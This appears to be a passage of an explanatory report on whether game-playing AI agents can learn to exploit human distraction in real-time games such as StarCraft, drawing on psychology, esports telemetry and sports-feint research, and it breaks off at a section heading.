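# Whether AI agents can learn to exploit human distraction in real-time games

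## What does it mean to exploit a player's attention in a real-time game?

Real-time strategy games are video games in which each player runs an economy and commands an army at the same time, without taking turns. The best known are Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft, first released in 1998, and its successor, StarCraft II. Because play is continuous, players have more tasks than they can attend to properly. Skilled players deliberately add to their opponents' load by faking attacks, striking several places at once and interrupting their work. AI agents now play these games at a high level, but it is less clear whether they can learn to use these tactics against people, and what information about people they would need to do so.

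A common StarCraft II tactic called a drop shows most of what exploiting a player's attention involves. As two armies of similar size approach each other in the middle of the map, one player flies a transport carrying a few soldiers around the edge and unloads them among the other player's workers, which gather the minerals and gas that pay for everything else. The defender's army could quickly kill the soldiers, but it is elsewhere, so they keep killing workers until the defender responds.

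The defender may well not have seen the transport coming. Players see only the ground near their own units and buildings. A "fog of war" hides enemy movements everywhere else, so players have to send units to see what the opponent is doing. Even the visible part of the map does not fit into one view. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) describe two displays in *StarCraft II*, a coarse minimap of the whole world and a detailed screen that shows one section of it, the camera view, where most actions take place. To deal with the drop, the defender has to move the camera home, and the battle then continues off screen.

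Each step of the response also uses up commands. Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), which Blizzard's *Game Guide* defines as the average number of clicks or hotkey presses per minute. People typically manage between 30 and 300, according to Vinyals and colleagues, and professionals often spike above 500. At 180 APM, a reasonable figure for an intermediate player, someone who spends five seconds rescuing workers uses fifteen commands that could have gone to the army.

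Players distinguish "micro", the direct control of units in a fight, from "macro", which is constructing buildings, training units and expanding the economy. *Divide and Conquer*, an essay on competitive strategy, illustrates micro with a fight between two groups of ten marines. If nobody directs them, both sides scatter their fire more or less at random. A player who orders all ten to shoot one enemy at a time will probably have four marines left when the opponent has none. Since the armies were equal, the difference came from that player's attention to the fight.

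Tom Cadwell, a leading early StarCraft player known as Zileas, therefore counted "concentration" as a third resource beside minerals and gas. In a passage the essay reproduces, Cadwell defines it as the time a player has to spend focusing on a task, and observes that the opponent's supply is finite too. Cadwell argues that a player with more concentration can destroy an opponent with equal resources and unit control by making several coordinated attacks in different places. This is an expert's testimony about the original StarCraft, without measurements, but it explains the central idea that an opponent can attack a player's attention because it is limited.

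### Feints, multi-front attacks and disruption

An attention attack is any move whose value comes partly from where the opponent's limited attention goes. The drop also does damage that doesn't depend on attention, because losing workers hurts the defender no matter how alert they are. Attention attacks come in three kinds, which can look identical on the map but affect the opponent differently.

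A *feint* changes what the opponent believes. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-90* (2023), a field manual on tactics, defines it as making contact with the enemy solely to deceive them about the location or time of an attack. Games require a slightly wider definition, in which a feint is an action that looks like the start of one move, made so that the opponent responds to it while another move follows. If the drop persuades the defender that the main assault is coming at home, and they turn the whole army around, it has worked as a feint even if it kills nothing. Feints work largely because players have hidden information. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) notes that the fog of war allows players to fake commitment to a strategy or prevent the opponent from scouting.

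Some research games reduce the feint to its basic form. In Running With Scissors, two players walk around collecting tokens for rock, paper or scissors before they confront each other, and each can try to see what the other is picking up. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) includes a test against a "gullible" opponent, trained to counter whatever single choice the other player seems to be making. A player beats this opponent by heading for rock, letting it collect paper, and then collecting scissors. In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) quantify what such a trick earns. They study opponents who react only to how often they have seen each action, and define the "deception bonus" as the payoff of the best deceptive plan minus the payoff of the best fixed mixture of actions, which means choosing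 at random with set probabilities.

A *multi-front attack* consists of simultaneous or closely timed attacks in separate places. It exploits the defender's need to handle them one after another, so it can work without deception, even against a defender who understands exactly what is happening. Suppose that a raid kills one worker a second and that the defender needs three seconds to deal with it. Three raids at well-separated times then kill nine workers in all. If the same raids land together, the defender stops the first after three seconds, the second after six and the third after nine, and loses eighteen workers. In general, if *n* raids each need *t* seconds of handling and kill *r* workers a second, the defender loses *rtn*(*n* + 1)/2 workers when the raids are simultaneous and *rtn* when they are well separated.

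*Disruption* interrupts what the opponent is doing, usually through small, repeated raids. Blizzard's glossary calls this "harassment", but describes only the damage to the economy or to production. In *Resource Management*, an essay on the StarCraft site Team Liquid, a player argues that forcing the opponent to divert attention is an advantage in itself, whatever the raid destroys. A few basic soldiers can easily kill an Oracle, a flying unit used against workers, but noticing it in time is hard. The essay's best example is a nuclear strike in a two-against-two game. The game announces the launch to everyone, and both defenders stop what they are doing to search their bases for a small red dot. Meanwhile, the enemy advances and destroys a large part of their army.

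The three kinds make different demands on the defender. A feint works only if the defender looks at it, while a raid on workers does the most damage when it goes unnoticed. In practice, one action often combines several kinds. For example, an old Blizzard strategy guide, *Massive Air Drop*, recommends unloading troops among the workers because this is "most confusing and damaging to the enemy".

Some tactics resemble attention attacks but work for other reasons. Cadwell liked to send illusory aircraft along with real transports so that the anti-aircraft defences would waste their shots. Those defences fire without orders, so the decoys exploit a targeting rule in the game and would work even if the defender were watching everything. Attacking in several places also works partly without distraction, because it splits the enemy's army as well as the enemy's attention, and a split army is weaker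 at every point no matter who commands it.

### Why speed is a different matter

A player can also win by giving more commands, or more precise ones. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that simple StarCraft II bots have for years controlled dozens of units individually in combat, which no person can do. These bots still could not win a match against a highly skilled human. A defender may lose a fight against such control even while giving it full attention, so this advantage does not depend on distraction.

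An attack on three fronts both requires speed and strains the defender's attention, so the two are easy to confuse. Between humans, it also strains the attacker's attention, since someone has to watch and command all three groups. Cadwell therefore recommended the tactic only for a player with more concentration to spare than their opponent. An agent that can observe all its units without moving a camera avoids most of this strain. It might attack in three places because it controls three groups well, and the same attack might beat even a defender who could not be distracted.

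We can tell the cases apart by comparing the human with an imaginary defender who has the same skill, speed and material but can attend to everything at once. Anything a move gains against the human beyond what it would gain against this defender is due to the human's limited attention. In the example of the three raids, the imaginary defender deals with all of them in three seconds and loses nine workers. The human loses eighteen, so limited attention accounts for half of the damage. Nobody can build exactly such a defender, so experimenters have to find a workable substitute.

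If an agent wins through speed, a cap on its APM should remove the advantage, and its record is little evidence of whether training fitted it to human weaknesses. An agent that has learned when people look away could keep winning at human speed. Counting actions is not enough to tell which has happened. Korzekwa found that in one game between the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and DeepMind's AlphaStar, MaNa reached his peak APM by flicking between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat.

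### How an agent learns to play

Most agents of this kind learn by *reinforcement learning*. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a thesis by one of that program's developers, sets out the standard formal version. At each moment *t*, the agent has a history *h* of everything it has observed and done. Its *policy*, π(*a* | *h*), gives the probability of each possible action *a* after that history, and in modern systems a neural network computes it. The aim is to maximise the expected sum of future rewards, sometimes with later rewards discounted. AlphaStar's training used a second network to estimate how much reward was still to come. The update made actions more probable when they led to better results than this estimate, and less probable when they led to worse ones.

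In StarCraft, the main reward is a single value for a win, tie or loss at the end of the game, with zeros until then. It has no term for distracting the opponent. An agent can learn to feint from this reward only if it wins more often in games where it feints, and it has to learn this from a result that may come thousands of steps later.

The opponent during training is therefore decisive. In *self-play*, the agent practises against current or earlier copies of itself, so it never runs out of opponents at its own level. Self-play alone explores poorly in a game as large as StarCraft. Choi illustrates this with the Banshee, an aircraft that can turn invisible. To use it well, a player must scout the enemy's defences, construct a series of buildings, research the cloaking technology and then steer the aircraft in and out at the right moments. If any step is missing, the plan is worse than not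 trying, so trial and error seldom finds it. Developers therefore often begin with *imitation learning*, training the network to predict players' next actions in recorded human games. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that an agent trained by imitation alone already beat the game's built-in "Elite" computer opponent in 95% of games.

Three further terms come from game theory. A *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In an example from *DeepMind Lab2D* (2020), the best response to someone who always plays rock is paper. An *equilibrium strategy* is one that no opponent can take advantage of, because it assumes the opponent plays perfectly. In rock-paper-scissors, it means choosing each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against everyone, including very bad players.

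*Exploitation* means leaving the equilibrium strategy to profit from an opponent's particular weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter each, with a win scoring +1 and a loss −1. Always playing paper then earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, while the equilibrium strategy earns zero. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every round. Real-time games share this circular structure. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald and Tsang, 2026) describes a stripped-down fighting game in which no option dominates, so a player who commits to a single one is easy to exploit. DeepMind likewise compared StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors, and chose the agents that faced professionals from the "least exploitable" mixture its training had produced. That choice protects an agent against strong opponents but does not direct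 it towards human weaknesses.

### One question or three?

Whether an agent can learn to exploit human distraction is really several questions, and they call for different evidence.

Recordings of matches could show whether an agent can produce the behaviour at all, but this is an easy test to pass. A programmer can script a drop, and an agent that imitates human games may copy the feints in them. Deceptive moves can also arise where attention plays no part. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows an agent bluffing about the rank of its hidden pieces in a turn-based board game, where the opponent can study the whole board before replying.

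*Can an agent learn the behaviour because humans are limited?* Training must expose the agent to human limits, through real people, records of their games or a program that imitates their lapses, and the agent should stop favouring the tactic when those limits are removed. Human professionals meet this condition because they have spent years playing one another. After losing 5–0 to AlphaStar, Komincz remarked on how much his own game "relies on forcing mistakes and being able to exploit human reactions". An agent that has played only copies of itself lacks this experience, and Choi warns that strategies developed without humans may not be relevant against them.

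*Can the agent adapt its raids to one player?* Some players bring their whole army home to stop two soldiers, while others let their workers die. An adaptive agent would learn which kind of player it faced, during a match or over a series, and choose its raids to suit. Ahmadi and colleagues show that a version of this is feasible on a small scale. They give an algorithm for learning to deceive an opponent whose decision rule is unknown, as long as that rule depends only on counts of past actions. But a StarCraft player reacts to much more than counts, provides only a handful of games to learn from, and may spot the pattern and leave a few workers out as bait.

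## Which human limits could an opponent exploit?

A defender facing a drop has to notice it, decide what to do, move the camera home, give orders and then resume what they were doing. Psychologists have found delays and lapses at each of these steps, mostly in tasks far simpler than StarCraft. Some delays last a few hundredths of a second and others several seconds, so some are more useful to an attacker than others. A defender who responds 50 milliseconds late to a raid that kills one worker a second loses almost nothing.

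### Reacting and choosing

Simple reaction time is the delay before a single prepared response, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. In young adults it is usually a little over 200 milliseconds. Choice reaction time is longer, because the person must also work out which response fits the signal. William Hick measured the difference in *On the Rate of Gain of Information* (1952), using a set of lamps with a key for each. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of possible signals, which Hick expressed as RT = *b* log₂(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of equally likely signals and *b* is a constant for the person and the task. If *b* is 150 milliseconds, a fairly typical value, then choosing among three signals takes 300 milliseconds and choosing among seven takes 450.

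An attacker can therefore slow a defender slightly by keeping several threats open, though a defender who scouts well has fewer to prepare for. Practice removes much of this delay. In an experiment by Mowbray and Rhoades (1959), one participant chose among four signals as quickly as between two after tens of thousands of responses. Practice can shorten simple reaction time less, because much of it is the time that nerve signals take to travel from the eye to the brain and then to the hand. Both delays last a fraction of a second, which can decide a fighting game, where a punch may land before anyone could respond, but rarely decides a raid on workers.

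### Two signals at once

People respond late to a second signal if it arrives while they are still dealing with the first. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. In a typical experiment, participants press one of two keys to report whether a tone is high or low, and a moment later classify a letter with the other hand. The shorter the gap between the tone and the letter, the more slowly they respond to the letter.

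Harold Pashler, whose reviews shaped modern research on this effect, attributed it to a bottleneck in selecting a response. *Dissociating Task Selection and Response Selection in Dual-Task Contexts* divides each task into perceiving the signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. In the bottleneck model, people can perceive two signals at once but select only one response at a time.

Suppose two tasks each need 100 milliseconds for perception, 200 for selection and 100 for execution. Either task alone takes 400 milliseconds. If both signals appear together, the second task waits 200 milliseconds for selection to become free, so its response takes 600. If the second signal comes 100 milliseconds after the first, the wait falls to 100. In general, when both signals take equally long to perceive, the second response is delayed by max(0, *s* − *d*), where *s* is the selection time of the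 first task and *d* is the gap between the signals. Measured delays can be larger. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* puts them at half a second or more even for simple button presses, enough to add about seven metres to the braking distance of a car at 30 miles an hour.

Researchers disagree about the nature of the bottleneck. Some think it is a fixed part of the mind's structure, while others, according to *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts*, think people handle the tasks in turn as a strategy. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes a model in which both selections happen at the same time but share a limited capacity.

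The dispute bears on whether training can protect a defender. Van Selst, Ruthruff and Johnston (1999) found that 36 practice sessions cut the delay from about 350 milliseconds to about 50. The bottleneck may still have been there, with practice only shortening *s*. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* considers another explanation, that trained people load the information for both tasks into memory more efficiently and so lose less time between them. An attacker can therefore count on some queueing, but the delay may shrink as the defender practises.

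Even the full delay is short by StarCraft standards. It would matter only if two raids needed a response within a few tenths of a second of each other, and even then the defender would lose less than one extra worker. If a raid takes three seconds to deal with, slower processes must account for most of that time.

### Switching tasks and resuming them

One limit an opponent could exploit is the delay when people switch from one kind of task to another. Rogers and Monsell (1995), in *Costs of a Predictable Switch Between Simple Cognitive Tasks*, showed participants pairs of characters such as "G7". Participants classified the letter as a vowel or consonant for two trials, then the digit as odd or even for the next two, and so on. They always knew which task was coming, but they were still slower on the first trial after each switch, by about 200 milliseconds in the basic experiment. Extra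 time to prepare reduced this delay but did not eliminate it, even when participants had more than a second.

Interruptions can also make people lose their place. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) taught 300 people a procedure with a fixed order of steps and occasionally interrupted them with a short typing task. Interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled the rate at which participants resumed at the wrong step, and interruptions of 4.4 seconds tripled it.

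Altmann and colleagues' study is probably the best laboratory evidence for why disruption works. Like its participants, a StarCraft player follows steps in a fixed order, and even a harmless raid may draw the player's attention away for several seconds and make them forget the next building. But the participants were new to their procedure, whereas a professional has played the same opening thousands of times and can see on the screen which buildings are missing.

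### Tracking and noticing

A player who knows about several enemy groups still has to keep track of them. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed people ten identical crosses, marked up to five of them as targets and then moved all ten at random. When one of the objects flashed, participants judged whether it was a target. With five targets, they were right about 87% of the time. Pylyshyn and Storm calculated that someone shifting a single focus of attention from one target to the next would have been right only about 40% of the time. They concluded that people can follow several objects in parallel, and many later writers treated four or five objects as a fixed limit.

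Alvarez and Franconeri disputed this in *How Many Objects Can You Track?* (2007). Their participants could follow up to eight slow objects, but only one at the highest speeds. On this view, people divide a limited resource among the objects, and fast objects need more of it. The number of groups an attacker sends is therefore a poor guide to how hard they are to follow, and two fast groups may be harder than five slow ones. Experience also seems to help, since Green and Bavelier (2006) found that players of action games could track more objects than non-players. Tracking is also easier in StarCraft than in the laboratory in one respect, because units differ in appearance and a player who loses one can often recognise it again.

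People can also miss something in plain view. In *Gorillas in Our Midst* (1999), Simons and Chabris asked 192 observers to watch a short film of two teams passing basketballs and count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for about five seconds. About 46% of the observers did not notice. Observers who counted passes by the team in black noticed the black gorilla more often than those who watched the team in white, which suggests that people are more likely to overlook things that differ from what they are looking for.

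Expertise is not reliable protection. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) put a picture of a gorilla into lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search them for signs of cancer. Twenty missed the gorilla. A StarCraft professional is better placed because a drop is a familiar danger and the game warns players when their units come under attack. But the warning comes only once the attack has begun, and a player in the middle of a battle may be receiving many warnings.

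### What StarCraft recordings show

StarCraft II saves the players' commands and camera movements from each match, so researchers can measure how people divide their attention in real play. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, analysed one game from each of 3,360 players at seven levels of skill, from the beginners' Bronze league to 55 professionals. They identified "perception-action cycles" in each game. A cycle starts when the camera settles on one place for at least about 230 milliseconds, includes one or more actions there, and ends when the camera moves on. These cycles took up about 87% of playing time.

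The average player completed 18 cycles a minute and took about five actions in each. The first action came 720 milliseconds after the camera settled. Bronze players typically spent five seconds on a cycle and professionals about half as long, but the number of actions per cycle hardly changed with skill.

These cycles resemble the queue that a multi-front attack exploits much more closely than the refractory period does. Suppose each raid kills a worker a second and takes one cycle to deal with. By the formula given earlier, a Bronze player loses 30 workers to three simultaneous raids and a professional loses 15. If the raids come at well-separated times, the losses are 15 and 7.5. Practice halves the damage, but simultaneous raids still double it for both players, because each has only one camera. These numbers are only illustrative, since real raids may need more than one visit and a good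 player can give some orders through the minimap or with keyboard shortcuts.

The delay before the first action was one of the two best predictors of skill in four of the five comparisons that Thompson and colleagues made between leagues two steps apart. Between the strong amateurs of the Diamond league and professionals, it ranked fourth, behind actions per minute and two measures of how often players used keyboard shortcuts for groups of units. Worker production helped distinguish the lower leagues from each other, but not Diamond players from professionals. The researchers suggest that by then it has become automatic and needs little attention. They did not test this directly, but proposed giving players an additional task to see whether worker production suffered. If they are right, disruption should harm a beginner's economy more than an expert's.

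Even skilled players slow down with age. In *Over the Hill at 24*, Thompson, Blair and Henrey (2014) took 3,305 players aged 16 to 44 from the same data and fitted a line that could change slope at any age. The best fit put the change at 24, with a plausible range of 20 to 29, and from then on the delay after a camera move grew. A Bronze player aged 39 was about 150 milliseconds slower per cycle than an otherwise equal player of 24, which adds up to 30 seconds over the 200 cycles of a typical 15-minute game. The decline was no smaller in the higher leagues. Older players seemed to compensate by choosing units and abilities that need less precise control, and their worker production showed no decline with age.

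Thompson, O'Camb and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of performance during domain change in an esport*, followed 107 players through 81,655 games to test whether practice makes players faster. A single game from each person cannot show this, since quick people may be the ones who reach the higher leagues. The researchers converted the delay after a camera move into a scale of leagues and found that players gained roughly 1.3 leagues for every 1,000 games. Most of this speed survived changes to the game. The study detected no loss among 32 players with enough games before and after a major update, and playing with an unfamiliar army slowed players by only about a quarter of a league. But years spent on the original StarCraft did not reliably predict how fast people were in their first games of the sequel. The delay thus depends partly on knowing this particular game, and an attacker cannot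 infer it from how quickly someone presses a key in a laboratory.

None of these studies measured how long players take to notice an attack. The 720 milliseconds begin after a player has decided where to look, and the player may already know what to do there. A full response to a drop also includes the time before that decision, which may be much longer if the player is absorbed in a battle.

### Feints in sport

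Research on feints comes mostly from sport. In a basketball head fake, a player looks one way and passes the other. Güldenpenning, Schulze Frielinghaus and colleagues (2026), in *Early postural dynamics reveal the rapid processing of fake social cues*, showed films of passes with and without head fakes to 20 sport students who were not trained basketball players. The students stood on a plate that measured shifts in their weight, and moved sideways to hit a button as if to intercept the ball. They began to move after 388 milliseconds without a fake and 434 with one. Their movement was also slower after a fake, which delayed their response by about 70 milliseconds in all.

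The plate showed that the fake had also misdirected them. To move left, a person first shifts their weight to the right and pushes off. After a fake, the students first made a small weight shift as if to move in the direction of the player's head, then corrected it about 100 milliseconds later. They all still reached the correct button. When they only had to name the direction aloud, the fake slowed them by a similar amount, but their bodies made no false start. A feint therefore disrupts an observer more when they are already preparing to act.

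Timing is important because people cannot always cancel a movement they have begun. *The limits of action control for deceptive actions in sports* (Wickemeyer, Güldenpenning and Weigelt, 2025) examines the pump fake, in which a player pretends to shoot so that the defender jumps. The researchers asked 21 students to watch a film of a jump shot and leap up to hit a button on the ceiling at the moment the ball left the shooter's hand. In a quarter of the trials, the film stopped early and ran backwards, and the students had to stay on the ground. The researchers adjusted the moment of reversal until each student held back about half the time. This point of no return came 462 milliseconds before the ball would have left the hand, compared with 177 milliseconds in an earlier version of the task where participants only had to lift a finger. Part of the gap exists because a jump takes longer to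 carry out, but a clear difference remained after the researchers corrected for this.

The point of no return did not move during the experiment, although the students got better at timing their jumps. They also became more hesitant, hitting the button 17 to 25 milliseconds later on a real shot that followed a fake than on one that followed another real shot. Even a failed feint can slow a defender's response to the next genuine attack. *Deceptive actions in combat sports* criticises laboratory research for largely ignoring this, since most experiments measure the response to a single fake but not its effect on later exchanges.

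#### What expertise changes

*How to Trick Your Opponent* (Güldenpenning, Kunde and Weigelt, 2017) reviewed 24 articles on deception in sport. Of the 21 studies that directly compared deceptive with honest actions, 17 found that deception made people worse at predicting what would happen. Sixteen studies found that experts did better than novices, but in most of those, deception still misled the experts to a lesser degree.

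Whether trained athletes have an advantage depends on what researchers measure. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring athletic expertise and conflict processing*, compared 22 trained basketball players with 22 people who had no such training. The players responded faster overall, in 853 milliseconds against 916, but the head fake slowed both groups by about 20 milliseconds, so the players were no better at ignoring it. *Influence of sport expertise in facilitating and inhibiting the recognition* recounts a boxing experiment in which experts did worse than less experienced boxers. The experts responded to 47% of feints, compared with 30% for intermediate boxers and 23% for beginners. Someone who is good at reading an opponent's early movements can benefit more from them, but is also open to more deception because the opponent can fake those movements.

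Experts may also make better use of their time. In a virtual-reality rugby study reviewed by Güldenpenning and colleagues, experienced players waited longer than novices before moving and made fewer mistakes when the attacker sidestepped. In another study, skilled footballers moved early and needed longer to correct themselves after a fake, but made up for it by running faster. *Expertise and Deceptive Movements in Sport* (Raffan, Mann and Savelsbergh, 2024) distinguishes giving false information from hiding true information. When tennis players hid the direction of a stroke until late in the movement, skilled opponents had little information to go on and lost part of their usual advantage.

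Falling for a feint is not always bad judgement. An earlier study cited by Wickemeyer and colleagues found that about 73% of pump fakes (faked shots) in the NBA succeed. Defenders know the trick, but if they never jumped, they would leave every real shot unchallenged. A StarCraft player has a similar problem when a transport appears at the edge of the base. It may be empty, but if it carries troops and the player ignores it, they could lose most of their workers.

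#### What warning changes

People adapt to how often an opponent fakes. In one of the experiments that Güldenpenning and colleagues reviewed, head fakes slowed novices when 25% or 50% of passes were fakes, but not when 75% were. In *Context-specific adaptation for head fakes in basketball*, Güldenpenning, Böer and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could adapt to several opponents at once. They told 34 students that one player would fake 20% of the time, another 50% and another 80%, and then showed them photographs of the three in random order. Averaged over all three players, fakes did not slow the students, but fakes by the player who rarely faked still slowed them by 17 milliseconds.

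The students had been warned and had also experienced hundreds of passes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of experience. The researchers attribute much of the adaptation to memory of the last similar pass rather than to a deliberate strategy. Advice about where to look has also had limited success. Raffan and colleagues describe a study in which expert coaches told basketball defenders to watch the attacker's torso, but the players kept watching the head or the ball and falling for fakes. Feints are therefore likely to work best when they are rare, and repeated feints soon lose their effect.

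### From the laboratory to expert play

The size of a laboratory effect depends heavily on the materials. In one experiment in Güldenpenning and colleagues' review, the head fake slowed responses by 6 milliseconds with still photographs and 56 with video. It made no difference in that study whether people pressed a button or moved their whole body. Figures from photographs may therefore understate what happens in a real match. But most participants in these experiments watch passively, while a real defender can move first, set traps or gather more information. Raffan and colleagues call for studies that let both sides interact and that involve more than two players.

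StarCraft also differs from sport in that players can reverse most commands with another click, whereas a basketball player who has jumped cannot come down early. In *Over the Hill at 24*, Thompson and colleagues note that enemy armies are usually too far apart to punish a wrong order before the player corrects it. The few hundredths of a second that a head fake gains would therefore be worth very little in StarCraft. A feint there has to draw the opponent into a commitment that takes longer to undo, such as marching an army to the wrong side of the map. If the march takes ten seconds, a defender who recognises the trick on arrival needs another ten seconds to get back.

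## How would one model a human player's focus and reactions?

To exploit a player's attention, an agent needs to predict where the player will look and how soon they will respond. Training usually takes far more games than people can play, so developers would probably train the agent against a human model, a program that predicts what someone will notice, when they will react and what they will do, including their mistakes. The experiments and StarCraft recordings described above show roughly how long reaction delays are, but a model must also specify how the delays combine when several things happen at once.

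### The state of a player's attention

A simple model of a StarCraft defender tracks four things: where the player is looking, how long ago they last saw every other place, what task they are doing, and how many commands they can still give in the next few seconds. Together these make up the model's *state*. For example, a player might be watching a battle in the middle of the map, have last seen the home base 20 seconds ago, be halfway through ordering a retreat, and be able to give three commands a second (180 actions per minute, or APM).

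Old information is less reliable, and research on driving offers a way to calculate by how much. Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, model drivers who glance away from the road at a touchscreen. While the driver looks away, the model estimates the car's position from memory, and its uncertainty σ grows at every time step:

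σ_new = √(σ_old² + σ_p² + σ_t²)

σ_p stands for unpredictable movement of the car and σ_t for errors in the driver's sense of time. A driver who starts out certain of the car's position becomes twice as uncertain after looking away for four times as long. When the driver looks back, the model combines the remembered position with the new observation and gives more weight to whichever is more precise. A StarCraft player probably becomes uncertain about an unwatched base faster than this, because an enemy can choose to attack when the player isn't looking.

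The model then needs a rule for where the player looks next. A simple rule gives each place a score, *w*₁ × alarm + *w*₂ × value + *w*₃ × age, where "alarm" is 1 if the game has just announced an attack there and 0 otherwise, "value" is what the player could lose there, and "age" is how old the player's information about the place is. The probability of looking at a place next is proportional to *e* raised to its score. If *w*₁ is 2 and two places differ only in that one has an alarm, the player looks at that one first about 88% of the time. The weights can vary between people, and a player who rushes home to stop two soldiers has a high *w*₁.

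Detection takes time too. *Image Features Influence Reaction Time* (2022) models the delay before the eyes jump to a target, which depends on the target's contrast, level of detail and position. Yoon, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Visually-Guided Aim-and-Shoot Behavior in First-Person Shooters*, assume that errors in judging a target's position grow in proportion to its distance from the point of gaze. A dot in the corner of the minimap is therefore hard to detect for someone watching the centre of the screen. These effects concern fractions of a second, so a model of the player also needs some chance that an absorbed player misses the dot altogether. If the player has a 30% chance of noticing it in each second, it goes unnoticed for a little over three seconds on average.

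Finally, a priority rule determines which task the player handles first when several are waiting.

### Decisions with part of the picture missing

Researchers usually describe decisions made with incomplete information as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward, and a set of observations. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the observations reveal only part of the state. *Modeling Rational Adaptation of Visual Search to Hierarchical Structures* (2024) uses a POMDP to describe a person who can take in only part of their surroundings.

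Since the decision-maker does not know the state, it works with a *belief*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, it updates the belief *b* by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ_s P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

The sum is a prediction of how the world has changed since the last observation, and the first factor gives more weight to states in which the new observation was likely.

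Both players in StarCraft must act on incomplete information. The defender can't see what is outside the camera view, and an attacking agent can't see what the defender is paying attention to, because the game doesn't show one player the other's screen. The agent has to infer it from the movements of enemy units. Suppose it thinks the defender is equally likely to be watching the battle or not, and then sees enemy soldiers retreat one by one as they are wounded. If such precise control occurs 80% of the time when a player is watching and 20% when they are not, the probability that the defender is watching rises from 50% to 80%, so this would be a good moment to unload a transport elsewhere.

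### A worked example

Suppose that a defender facing several attacks at once stops the first after 0.75 seconds and each additional one 2 seconds after the last, and that an unattended attack does 10 damage per second. These numbers are illustrative. The 0.75-second delay is close to the 720 milliseconds that players in the StarCraft recordings took to act after moving the camera. The 2-second delay gives a player at 180 APM time for six commands, about as many as one visit to a location requires.

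One attack then does 7.5 damage. With two simultaneous attacks, the second lasts 2.75 seconds and does 27.5 damage, for a total of 35. A third lasts 4.75 seconds and raises the total to 82.5. The imaginary defender who handles all fronts in parallel would stop each attack after 0.75 seconds.

| Simultaneous attacks | Damage with one camera | Damage if handled in parallel | Due to limited attention |
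|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 22.5 | 60 |

In general, if each attack does *d* damage per second, the player responds to the first after *f* seconds, and each later attack waits *w* seconds longer than the one before, then *n* simultaneous attacks do *d*[*nf* + *wn*(*n* − 1)/2] damage. The first term grows in proportion to *n*, while the second, which is due to limited attention, grows roughly with *n*². When *f* and *w* are equal, this is the formula for simultaneous raids given earlier.

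Damage also depends on the timing of the attacks. If the second attack starts *g* seconds after the first, its extra wait falls to max(0, 2 − *g*) seconds. Two attacks a second apart do 25 damage, and two attacks at least two seconds apart do only 15, the same as against the parallel defender. An agent that learned to exploit this defender should therefore start its attacks at nearly the same time.

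A feint can exploit the same queue. Suppose a harmless decoy and a real attack appear together. The real attack does 7.5 damage if the defender deals with it first, and 27.5 if the defender deals with the decoy first. A defender who can't tell them apart and chooses at random takes 17.5 damage on average, so the decoy adds 10.

The damage a player takes depends heavily on how they prioritize threats. If one attack does 30 damage a second and the other 10, a defender who responds to the stronger one first loses 50, while one who responds to the weaker one first loses 90. An attacker would therefore want to know which threats a particular player overrates, and there are three main ways to find out.

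### Fitting a psychological theory

One approach takes an equation from psychology and fits its parameters to measurements of people. If *f*(*x*; θ) is the equation's prediction in situation *x* with parameters θ, and *y* is what a person did, one usually chooses the θ that minimises the sum of (*y* − *f*(*x*; θ))² over all observations. Hick's equation for choice reaction time is a simple case, with a single constant to fit. This approach is useful because an equation with few parameters needs little data, and each parameter has a meaning.

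*Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to opponents. It uses prospect theory, which holds that people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. A common form of the theory replaces a probability *p* with *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ). With γ = 0.6, the value in one of the paper's examples, a 1% chance counts as nearly 6% and a 99% chance as about 91%. In that example, a person chooses between two actions that earn 2.3 and 2.5 on average. The distortion makes the worse action look better, at 2.07 against 1.86. The modeled person chooses each action with probability proportional to its distorted value, and so picks the worse one about 53% of the time.

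The same curve might describe a defender who sends too many soldiers to meet a transport that is almost certainly empty. But psychologists developed prospect theory from choices between gambles with stated odds, while a player has about a second to guess what a transport contains. Wu and colleagues tested their method in simulations, which do not measure how accurately the theory predicts real opponents.

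### Imitating recorded play

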